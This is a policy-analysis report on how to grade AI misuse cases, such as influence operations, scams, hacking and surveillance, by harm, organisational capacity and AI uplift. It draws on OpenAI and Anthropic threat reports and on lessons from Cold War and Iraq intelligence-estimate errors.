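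One episode shows how the operators could get a large result from little work. They claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement many Poles blame for wartime massacres. They said some schools did so and sent back photographs. The Peruvian and Polish press then ran stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

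OpenAI confirmed that the articles existed. The audience came from newspapers, and much of the emotion came from old tensions between Poles and Ukrainians. The operators themselves apparently just sent some emails and helped get the story noticed, which did not require hundreds of staff.

OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it has disrupted at that level. The rating fits Nimmo's definition because a politician reacted publicly to one of the operation's stories. If the schools really held the events, the operation arguably belongs in Category Six, which covers direct effects on what people do offline. But the claim that the events took place comes from the operators, and OpenAI warns that they also took credit for things they had nothing to do with.

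Some of their boasts may link them to a larger organisation. They claimed credit for a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and for graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. Investigators had previously linked both to Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the Wagner Group's operations. Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken it over. Lautman describes leaked documents from which journalists identified more than 60 Politology operatives. OpenAI could not determine whether Politology was behind "Dark Clark", so the operators may have been reporting their own organisation's work or someone else's.

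The three measures give very different verdicts on this case:

- **Harm:** The Breakout Scale ranks it above every other operation that OpenAI has disrupted. It is right to treat the case as serious.
- **Organisational capacity:** Salaries, managers and regular reports are signs of a standing programme. But nothing known about its size would place it above the Chinese programme, with its hundreds of operators. An investigator who ranked cases by headcount would have underestimated it.
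- **Uplift:** The operation would rank low, because people did most of the work.

The low estimate of uplift may be slightly too low. An operation that depends on a superior for money also depends on its reports to that superior, and ChatGPT wrote those. If polished accounts of exaggerated successes persuaded someone in Russia to renew the budget, AI helped keep the programme going without writing any of its propaganda. Nobody outside the organisation knows whether this happened.

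### Borrowed audiences

A comparison within one operation gives better evidence of how much an audience matters. The Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report used ChatGPT to write social media comments and to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict, which it pitched to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles across roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Bot Mutiny reports that the articles were rated Category Four, while the comments, which drew little engagement, were rated Category Two.

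The same operators used the same model for both the articles and the comments, so neither their skill nor their access to AI explains why the articles went further. The articles did so because editors of publications with readers had accepted them. AI may well have helped, since an editor is more likely to accept an article in fluent English. One well-edited article could therefore be worth more to a propagandist than 1,000 extra comments, even if the comments would have taken more staff to write.

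OpenAI has seen the same pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that placed content in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

An impressive institution does not guarantee that kind of access. According to Lautman, in August 2026 OpenAI exposed the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think tank that copied other people's research and put scholars' names on articles they had not written. OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Three. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes the institute's reach as modest but its infrastructure as substantial. Its website was still publishing after the exposure. "Dark Clark" had real researchers and got its stories into newspapers, while most of the Burke Institute's posts drew few views. These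 are only two cases, but they suggest that a count of articles or affiliated experts is a poor guide to what a front organisation can do.

### What happens once someone is listening

Reach would matter less if AI made each message much more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show that AI can replace very skilled labour. However, experiment participants have already agreed to listen, while a propagandist on X still has to find an audience.

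Covert persuasion was much less effective than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

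Most influence operations differ from both halves of this experiment because they post short comments to strangers who may never reply. If covert persuasion by a chatbot that people chose to use for weeks barely changed their views, a few thousand comments from unknown accounts are unlikely to do better. A 1-point shift could still matter if it affected millions of users, but the groups in misuse reports are customers of popular chatbots and don't control them.

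The Iranian exiles who impersonated an activist partly avoided the problem because his contacts already knew him and would answer his messages. The operators could also have Claude hold many conversations at once. Added capacity should matter more in an operation like this than in one that posts to the public, although Anthropic does not report whether anyone changed their mind.

### Fraud

Romance scams also depend on private conversations, and extra labour leads to harm much more directly in them. One of the two Cambodian scams in OpenAI's February report, "Date Bait", advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in things like golf, yachts and fine dining. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted those who clicked. Workers using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram and pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last.

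ChatGPT also helped run the office. It translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysed accounts, and tracked the performance of three departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Daily reports listed a "kill" value for each victim, the amount the scammers hoped to take in a final payment. Someone applying Baker's measure would look for this kind of staffing and routine, and nearly all of it brought the scammers closer to taking victims' money.

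Scammers still need people who will reply, and OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason this scam attracted them. The operators could spend part of their takings on more advertisements and use AI to handle the extra conversations. A propagandist can buy advertisements too, but convincing readers of a false story does not raise money for more.

OpenAI believes the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The estimate depends on the scammers' own messages, and a manager at a scam centre has the same reasons to exaggerate as a manager at a troll farm. But fraud victims know how much they have lost, so investigators can compare an organisation's claims with complaints to the police. The FBI had already warned the public about the other Cambodian scam, in which fake lawyers offered to recover money lost to earlier frauds.

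Fraudsters can also move their staff from one scheme to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and for impersonating the police. The size of the group's workforce would be a better guide to what it could do next than the harm from any one scheme, because the group could still run others after that scheme ended.

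### When smaller targets become worth attacking

Hackers choose their targets partly by cost. Anthropic argues that AI reduces the skill and labour an attack requires but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so attackers can profit from targets that were once not worth the trouble. An attack is worth attempting if:

chance of success × payoff > cost of the attack

In an invented example, every attack has a 10 per cent chance of success, and AI cuts its cost from $5,000 to $500:

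| Payoff from a success | Number of targets | Average gain per attempt | Worth it at $5,000? | Worth it at $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10 | $10,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $10,000 | 100 | $1,000 | No | Yes |
| $1,000 | 1,000 | $100 | No | No |

In this example, the number of attacks rises from 10 to 110, while the attackers' expected takings only double, from $100,000 to $200,000. An investigator who judged the danger by the number of attacks would greatly overestimate the growth in losses. The result depends on how many targets of each size there are, and it counts only what the attackers gain. A small charity might suffer more from losing $10,000 than a large company would from losing $100,000, and people whose records are stolen suffer even if nobody pays a ransom.

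Anthropic's cases show that added hacking capacity can quickly lead to harm. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, criminals took hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records from a technology company.

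But hackers can attack many targets and still fail. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and never got access to it. Anthropic also cautions that the amount of work an AI does by itself is separate from the amount of harm. People directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report. An investigator could use an estimate of how many staff an AI replaced to predict how many attacks to expect, but not which one would be a disaster.

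### Harassment and surveillance

Police who want to frighten a dissident need to know who the person is and have some way of hurting them, but they don't need an audience. AI can do much of the work of identifying the person but gives police little help in hurting them.

The Chinese attempt to recruit informants in Syria shows the difference between added capacity and harm. The operator used Claude to turn messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels into profiles of people who might be open to an approach because they were short of money, disillusioned or separated from their families. The operator focused especially on people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic points out that the operator could use those relatives as leverage only with help from China's domestic security services.

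A private company could produce the same profiles with the same number of staff-equivalents without being able to threaten the relatives of the people profiled. The number of analysts an AI replaces is therefore a better warning of harm when the organisation using it can already arrest people, or works for one that can.

A security service has a limited number of officers who can question a suspect or visit a landlord. Once it has more names than they can deal with, another 1,000 files may make no difference. AI can still do harm at that point by helping officers choose whom to pursue. The Iranian staff, for example, used Claude to pick 39 opposition accounts from over 155,000 tweets.

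Investigators can seldom check whether added capacity led to harm. Fraud victims can report a loss, but a dissident who stops posting may not say why, and investigators can't count the people who never start. The published evidence on Mali's interception platform covers what the software can collect, but not whom the intelligence service has arrested as a result. Extra capacity probably leads to more harm here, but nobody has measured how much.

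### How well capacity predicts harm

The answer differs enough between activities that a single rule for all misuse would be misleading:

| Activity | What is usually scarcest | How well added capacity predicts harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mass posting and fake news sites | Readers | Badly |
| State media | Readers and viewers, beyond those the outlet already has | Badly, unless the extra labour opens up a new audience |
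| Placing false stories in real media | Editors, officials and politicians who will take them seriously | Badly if measured by headcount, better if measured by contacts and credibility |
| Fraud | People who respond, whom scammers can reach with paid advertising | Well |
| Criminal hacking | Targets worth the cost | Well for the number of victims, less well for the total loss |
| Harassment | Information about targets and power over them | Probably well, but outsiders can rarely measure it |
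| Surveillance | Officers who can act on the files | Not measurable on present evidence |

The Chinese "cyber special operations" fall into at least three of these rows. How much harm additional staff-equivalents would have done depends on how the 300 operators in the user's province divided their time, which OpenAI does not know. If they mostly posted about foreign politicians, the increase would probably have produced more posts that nobody read, but it could have done serious damage if they mostly threatened dissidents and watched their families.

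## Does judging by capability exaggerate the threat?

Investigators can badly misjudge what an organisation can do, and critics of capability-based assessment argue that they usually overestimate it. People blame an analyst who misses an attack more than one who warns of an attack that never comes, so analysts tend to assume the worst. AI providers that adopted Baker's measure might do the same, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong.

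Analysts can drift this way without being dishonest. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, explains that American intelligence officers often hedged towards the most plausible worst case. They thought an underestimate could bring disaster, whereas an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. Suppose an analyst must give a single number of enemy missiles, and believes that each missile left out of the estimate costs nine times as much as each imaginary one included in it. The number with the lowest expected cost then has a 90 per cent chance of being too high:

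chance of overestimating = cost of a missed missile / (cost of a missed missile + cost of an imaginary one)

A minister who takes that number for the analyst's best guess will usually be too worried.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 ICBMs in service by mid-1961, but it had only four by then.

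The agencies had good evidence about the missile itself. They had tracked test flights and photographed the test site, so they could estimate the missile's range, accuracy and warhead. They knew much less about how many missiles the Soviet Union was making or where it was putting them. In a briefing note from early 1961, included in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but thought the threat too serious to leave them out.

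Analysts assumed the Soviet Union would build missiles quickly because it seemed able to and had good reason to want them. They also decided that a lack of firm evidence of launch sites did not mean there were none. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that this left the agencies trying to prove a negative, which they could do only by photographing every possible site. Satellites made that feasible in 1961, and estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply within months.

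American politicians also misread the numbers. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the agencies projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, and people compared this with how many the United States planned to deploy. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates would now give the number the Soviet Union would probably deploy. This helped less than it should have, because the new "probable" figure for mid-1961 was still 140 to 200 missiles.

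Some of the people who made or used estimates of Soviet missile numbers benefited from high ones. In 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to receive more money for its own missiles, expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. All three had seen the same long pause in Soviet missile tests. The Air Force took it as a sign that the tests had succeeded, while the other two thought the Soviet engineers had run into trouble. John F. Kennedy used the Air Force's numbers in his presidential campaign. The Arms Control Association cautions that nobody can be sure of the Air Force's or Kennedy's motives.

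The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

But the same agencies that overestimated the Soviet weapons able to reach the United States also underestimated the missiles aimed at the Soviet Union's neighbours. In 1960 they expected the Soviet Union to deploy 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually had 709. Garthoff blames analysts for assuming that Soviet planners shared America's priorities.

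### Team B

In 1976 a group of presidential advisers who thought the CIA was too complacent persuaded its director, George Bush, to let outsiders examine the same secret evidence. The outsiders, known as Team B, formed two panels on technical questions and a third, the most controversial, on Soviet objectives.

Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the Soviets had 235. It predicted a mobile defence against ballistic missiles, which the Soviets never fielded. Team B also thought the CIA was wrong to expect only a small deployment of the SS-16 mobile missile, but the Soviet Union deployed none. When Team B found no evidence that Soviet scientists had new ways of detecting submarines without using sound, it treated the lack of evidence as ominous.

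Team B's most serious mistake was about the overall trend. It described a relentless military build-up that the Soviet economy would not restrain, just after Soviet leaders had cut the growth of military spending. It warned that within the decade Soviet leaders might expect enough military superiority to challenge the West directly. Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and pressing for disarmament. Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were wrong. He had drafted CIA estimates himself in the late 1950s, so he was hardly neutral, but the numbers of bombers and missiles support him.

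Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints part of Team B's report and argues that American analysts continue to make some of the mistakes the report criticised, such as looking at each weapons programme in isolation. That criticism may be sound even though Team B's own forecasts were poor.

Critics of capability estimates often recommend paying more attention to intent. Team B did so and became more alarmed, partly because its members inferred hostile intent from the growth of Soviet forces. Threat estimates also depend on what analysts count. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in total missile launchers and bombers in 1973, but by then the United States was fitting several warheads to each missile. In 1980 the United States still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

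### Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it probably had between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agents, but admitted they had little specific information about the stockpile.

Much of the evidence concerned items with more than one use. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes that most agencies believed were for enriching uranium, although specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. Satellites had photographed tanker trucks at suspected chemical weapons sites. A defector code-named "Curveball" had told German officials about mobile biological laboratories, and American analysts relied on his account without interviewing him.

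The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear programme the same year and apparently given up its biological programme in the mid-1990s. The tubes were for rockets. However, the group concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted to resume some of this work once sanctions ended, so the agencies had been roughly right about his intentions despite overestimating his weapons programmes.

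A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq was unarmed. They also saw more trucks at suspected chemical sites and concluded that activity there was increasing, but they saw more partly because satellites had begun photographing the sites more often.

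The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. It criticised the daily briefings for the president because their dramatic headlines and repetition made the evidence seem stronger than it was. The public version of the 2002 estimate also left out many qualifications and dissents that were in the secret version.

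### When analysts guessed too low

If capability estimates always ran high, policymakers could simply mark them down. Garthoff's figures for Soviet ICBMs show why this would not work:

| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | About 200 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
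| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

By the mid-1960s analysts could count existing missiles accurately, because satellites photographed the launch sites. But they assumed the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, which a few hundred could do. They should have doubted this, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000.

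In 1974 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 official forecasts of Soviet strategic forces, made from the early 1960s onwards, with what the Soviet Union had actually built. The top of the forecast range reached the real number in only nine of them. The New York Review of Books disputed his claim that American agencies consistently underestimated Soviet strength, arguing that the threat had rarely exceeded the estimated worst case. Wohlstetter was right about ICBMs in the late 1960s. Even the Air Force, usually the most pessimistic service, had forecast in 1964 that the Soviet Union would have no more than 900 in 1970. But his count began just after the missile gap, so it left out the largest overestimates.

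Analysts seem to have overcorrected for their last mistake. After the missile gap their forecasts were too low, and the growth they had failed to predict helped lead to Team B. Similarly, inspectors found after the Gulf War of 1991 that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than American agencies had believed, which made analysts reluctant to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt in 2002.

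Western agencies also greatly underestimated Biopreparat, the organisation at the centre of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union created it in the 1970s, after signing a treaty that banned such weapons, and disguised it as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. Western analysts suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, particularly after people died of anthrax near a military site in 1979. They learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Equipment with civilian uses, which analysts read too much into in Iraq, helped the Soviet Union hide a real weapons programme.

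The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and trained scientists. Yet its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody, and its plant for making nerve agent in bulk never worked as planned. This was partly because its members lacked tacit knowledge. Aum still made sarin and killed about 20 people with it in two attacks, so it was dangerous, but far less so than an investigator counting its assets would have expected.

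### The same causes in misuse reports

Analysts misread Iraq partly because they treated ordinary equipment as evidence of a weapons programme. Nearly everything an office does with a chatbot is similarly ambiguous, since companies and charities also translate posts, summarise articles and polish monthly reports. OpenAI's June 2026 report cites users' questions about school bullying, traffic enforcement and petitions as signs of a connection to China's public security system. These questions are reasonable evidence of where the users worked, but police everywhere deal with such matters.

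Some of the same users asked ChatGPT to propose a system for monitoring "key persons" on social media. The model gave general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it. An investigator who recorded this as a surveillance capability would be assuming the users were competent, much as someone might have assumed Aum's scientists were.

Threat actors exaggerate to their superiors. A manager who wants a larger budget may inflate staff numbers as well as results, or count officers who do the work only occasionally. Still, an adversary's own figure can be the best one available. Khrushchev also exaggerated to his enemies, but in January 1960 he gave the size of his armed forces as 3,624,000, about 700,000 below the American estimate. The CIA asked each of the US armed services to justify its part of the estimate, and in many cases they could not. The agencies then accepted Khrushchev's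 figure as substantially correct.

Selection caused part of that error. American analysts estimated the number of Soviet divisions well but overestimated how many soldiers were in each. The divisions they could observe closely were in East Germany, and these were much closer to full strength than most. Misuse reports likewise contain the cases that investigators noticed and found interesting. If a provider hires more investigators or improves its detection software, it will find more cases even if misuse stays the same, just as analysts saw more trucks in Iraq when satellites passed over more often.

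AI providers decide which cases to publish, only they have the prompts, and they have interests in the policies that follow. Baker made her proposal in OpenAI's newsletter, *The Prompt*, in an issue labelled "AI for DC", apparently for readers in Washington. The same issue included OpenAI's polling on AI as a national security matter and a description of how the company had strengthened its safeguards. Baker concluded that the advantage in AI would go partly to "whoever sets the defaults", meaning the norms and guardrails for its use. That argument is more persuasive if a foreign adversary is powerful, and so is the case for supporting American AI companies.

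Providers also have reasons to play down misuse. A company that says its own model greatly strengthened a foreign police force invites lawsuits and regulation, so it has an incentive to make the adversary look formidable and its own contribution look small. OpenAI's account of the "cyber special operations" fits this pattern. It describes a large Chinese organisation, Chinese models doing much of the work, and ChatGPT refusing to plan the campaign. The whole account may be true, and investigators could check several parts of it, but the parts that only OpenAI can see deserve the most caution. Critics raised the same concern about Anthropic's November 2025 report on espionage.

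### Data centres and OpenAI's June 2026 report

OpenAI had a more direct interest in the two Chinese campaigns about American technology that it described in June 2026. The "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign spread comments and cartoons blaming data centres, which OpenAI depends on, for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought the operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The "Tech and Tariffs" campaign criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI also connected it to accounts on X that falsely claimed hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data.

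OpenAI rated the activity against it as Category One on the Breakout Scale and did not rate the data-centre campaign. Neither had spread far, but OpenAI called both significant because operators were testing narratives against American AI. It also said that the activity against the company should raise concerns.

Some outside evidence supports taking the pattern seriously. In 2022, Spamouflage accounts attacked three rare-earth mining companies that threatened China's dominance of the industry. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant concluded that the accounts were trying to damage China's competitors. OpenAI adds that the accusations against ChatGPT came soon after Chinese leaders had made AI a national priority, though the timing could be a coincidence.

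This evidence concerns intent. OpenAI says little about capacity beyond describing a social media team's plans for building audiences and keeping accounts in use, and it gives no headcount for either campaign. None of the accounts accusing ChatGPT of a data leak appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI observed no uplift from its models in this part of the case. An estimate of capacity might have made the report less alarming by showing how little OpenAI knew about the organisations behind the campaigns.

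Other people soon used the report. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) observed that the report echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, expected it to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the debate. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* predicted a similar effect regardless of what the report concluded, and noted that much of the campaigns' material came from legitimate news stories.

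*China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, leaves out some of OpenAI's qualifications. It attributes both campaigns to operators working on behalf of Beijing. OpenAI had said that the first group probably worked for a company with provincial clients, and that it could not establish the second group's affiliation. Such mistakes could harm people who oppose a data centre near their homes if politicians dismiss them as victims of Chinese propaganda.

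### The bias of waiting for harm

Grading misuse by harm doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to understate the threat. Before Aum killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, its weapons programme would have scored close to zero for harm, although the cult had been trying to make weapons for years. The police at first suspected a local man of the Matsumoto attack, and nine months later Aum attacked the Tokyo subway.

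Past failures are also weaker evidence of future failure than they seem. If an operation has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it has about a 4 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row (0.9<sup>30</sup>). An investigator who has seen 30 failures therefore can't be confident that the next 30 attempts will all fail, since at that success rate about three of them would succeed on average.

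Supporters of harm-based grading can reply that exaggeration also does harm. Garthoff criticises the analysts who thought an overestimate would only add a margin of safety. He says they treated Soviet plans as fixed, when American decisions, including those based on the estimates, could affect what the Soviet Union built. In Iraq, mistaken estimates helped to justify a war. Whether overestimating or underestimating a threat does more harm depends on how people use the estimate. A false alarm does little harm if a provider uses the estimate only to decide which accounts to watch more closely.

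### Remedies from intelligence work

Intelligence services have had decades to learn from these mistakes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) recommended that estimates state their assumptions, evidence and reasoning, express disagreements openly, and note important changes from earlier estimates. It did not try to decide whether the CIA or Team B was right about the Soviet Union. After Iraq, American agencies adopted written standards that require analysts to explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption.

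AI providers could easily copy much of this. Analysts distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in the evidence for it. OpenAI, for example, could have written that the Chinese programme very probably existed, and stated moderate confidence in that judgement but low confidence in the figure of 300 operators. Anthropic already gives confidence levels for some of its attributions. Providers could also give separate figures for what an organisation could do and what it will probably do, as Gates promised for missiles.

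Another remedy is to test rival explanations of the same evidence. The figure of 300 might count full-time staff or include officers who sometimes help, or an official might have exaggerated it. The user said that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms. If all 300 people belonged to this unit, that would be about 167 posts each, or less than one per working day if they were made over a year. This would fit part-time work better than full-time posting. But the operators also posted on Chinese networks, OpenAI gives no period for the total, and the unit may have been only part of the provincial force. The calculation can't settle the question, but investigators can use it to decide what to look for next.

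Outside reviewers are harder to arrange. Team B could challenge the CIA because its members saw the same secret evidence, but researchers who doubt a misuse report rarely see the prompts. A provider could show them to a panel under a confidentiality agreement. It would have to choose the members carefully. The Senate committee found that the membership of the panel on Soviet objectives had predetermined the outcome, but that the two technical panels had a useful exchange with the government's analysts. Garthoff wrote that the CIA had needed an imaginative "Team C" in 1976. A good panel on AI misuse should likewise include someone willing to argue that the adversary is weaker than it looks.

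Providers could also return to old estimates and publish what they got wrong. An essay released by the CIA argues against keeping a statistical tally of correct judgements, because most are too easy. It compares such a tally to the batting average of a major league team playing amateurs. That is a good reason to check the few difficult judgements that matter most. Garthoff's comparison of missile forecasts with actual deployments is useful because each forecast had a number and a date.

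OpenAI could check some of its judgements this way, such as whether a banned network has reappeared, but it could not easily check the number of Chinese operators. The CIA learned the truth about the missile gap because it eventually had photographs of the launch sites and a well-placed spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky. AI providers have no equivalent source for a police office that runs its own models, so an estimate of its staff could remain wrong for years.

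## What can be measured, and which decisions each measure suits

An AI provider may never learn how many people work in a police office that runs its own models, but social media companies, governments and outside researchers can see some of what the office does. The grades anyone can give depend on what all these groups can observe together. Different decisions may also need different grades.

### Who can see what

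Social media companies usually notice an influence operation once its content is circulating, while Anthropic says it may see one that its operators are still planning. Governments and researchers have different sources again:

| Observer | Staffing | Routine | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Job titles, work reports and managers' instructions that users paste in | Templates, manuals and scheduled requests | Work that passes through its model, plus the users' own claims |
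| Social media company | Accounts that share devices or working hours | Repeated wording, coordinated timing, mass complaints about one person | Posts, views and removed accounts on its own platform |
| Government | Payrolls, defectors and intercepted messages, if its agencies can get them | Seized manuals, interviews with suspects | Offices, arrests and other offline activity |
| Outside researcher | Leaked staff lists, company records | Matching text and registration dates across websites | Public posts on many platforms |

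The number of accounts a provider sees is a poor measure of how many people are using them. One person in Bangladesh ran 29 Claude accounts. Another account, which Anthropic found was being used to draft a grant application for virus research, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Providers can measure some operations well, though. A Chinese app studio ran over 20 dating apps and had Claude play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. A worker who sent one message a minute for eight hours would send 480 a day, so matching this volume would have taken about 350 people working every day. At three messages a minute, it would have taken about 117. The range is wide, but it depends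 on a guess about typing speed rather than on a criminal's claims about the operation.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search like this is better evidence of how common a use is than hand-picked cases are, but it covers only the institutions that Anthropic could recognise.

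Only social media companies have the evidence needed to check some of the Chinese official's claims about the "cyber special operations", as OpenAI acknowledged. X, for instance, could check whether it received thousands of complaints about the dissident Hui Bo, and how many accounts sent them. Researchers could check more if companies shared such data. Twitter, as X was then called, used to release posts from state-linked accounts it had removed, and Meta has an archive of removed networks for researchers. AI providers publish lists of websites and accounts, but readers generally have to trust the providers' descriptions of the prompts.

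Once an organisation runs an open-weight model on its own computers, none of the four can routinely see what its staff ask the model to do. A social media company still sees the posts, and a government might recruit an insider, but neither would normally know how much of the work the model did or how many hours it saved. A provider that sees fewer requests from an organisation can't tell whether the work has stopped or moved to another model.

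Organisations that use a Chinese company's online service are less well hidden than those that run a downloaded model themselves. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, probably without telling them. These customers included engineers building a case-management system for a city police bureau in China. Anthropic learned of the system by luck, and would not have done so if the engineers had run a downloaded model.

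### Four cases, three grades

The grades in the next table are this report's own, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Harm includes intimidation and loss of privacy, and the organisation's capacity counts whether or not it came from AI. The last column covers only how the reporting company's own model changed what the actor could do.

| Case | Harm | Capacity | Difference made by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Medium (low confidence) | High (moderate confidence) | Low (moderate confidence) |
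| "Dark Clark" | High (moderate confidence) | Medium (low confidence) | Low (moderate confidence) |
| Malian surveillance platform | High (low confidence) | High (moderate confidence) | High (moderate confidence) |
| French agency network | Low (moderate confidence) | Low (moderate confidence) | High (low confidence) |

The Chinese programme's posts about Takaichi reached almost nobody, but its alleged intimidation of dissidents would be serious if true. A medium grade for harm is a compromise between the two, and confidence in it is low because the worst allegations are unconfirmed. The programme rates high for capacity even if the figure of 300 operators is wrong, because its reused accounts and websites suggest years of continuous work. The grade for the difference AI made is low, because ChatGPT mostly edited reports. The operators' own models may have made much more difference, and including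 them would change this grade from low to unknown.

"Dark Clark" rates high for harm because newspapers carried its false stories and officials had to deny some of them. Investigators could confirm the coverage but not what readers believed. OpenAI called the attempt the "most complex" of its kind, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The operation's complexity and paid researchers are some evidence of capacity, but its capacity grade is only medium because nobody has published a staff total. That grade would rise if the operators turned out to belong to Politology. AI made little difference, since people did most of the work.

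The Malian intelligence service has already installed its platform, which can collect calls and messages across the whole country. This is a serious intrusion even if it never leads to an arrest. Anthropic notes that the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. Confidence in the harm grade is low because no published case connects an arrest to the platform. The capacity grade reflects that a national agency now has a permanent tool, although the number of officers using it is unknown. Claude made a large difference to the consultant, who did the engineering without a team, but it may have made less difference to the agency, which could perhaps have bought a similar system from a foreign company.

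The French network had few readers, and Anthropic traced its roughly 70 sites to a single operator account, so it rates low on both harm and capacity. AI probably made a large difference for such a small operation. Rewriting the network's 8,913 articles in four months, or about 87 working days, would have taken about 20 writers at 5 articles a day each, or about 5 writers at 20 a day. Those writers would also have had to cover about 20 languages. Confidence is low because the writing speeds are guesses, and older software could have copied and translated many of the articles without a language model.

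Only the Malian platform rates high on every measure. The French network ranks last on harm and capacity but joint first on the difference AI made, while "Dark Clark" ranks joint first on harm and joint last on the difference AI made. Averaging the grades would hide these differences. With three points for high, two for medium and one for low, the Chinese programme and "Dark Clark" would both score six, although the Chinese programme mainly threatens dissidents and "Dark Clark" mainly deceives newspaper readers.

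People already read more into a single grade than it measures. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes the Breakout categories of "Dark Clark" and the Iranian campaign as ratings of "severity". The Breakout scale measures reach, and it has no category for a system that secretly records telephone calls, such as the Malian platform. A reader who mistakes reach for severity could conclude that the platform matters less than a false story about a water company.

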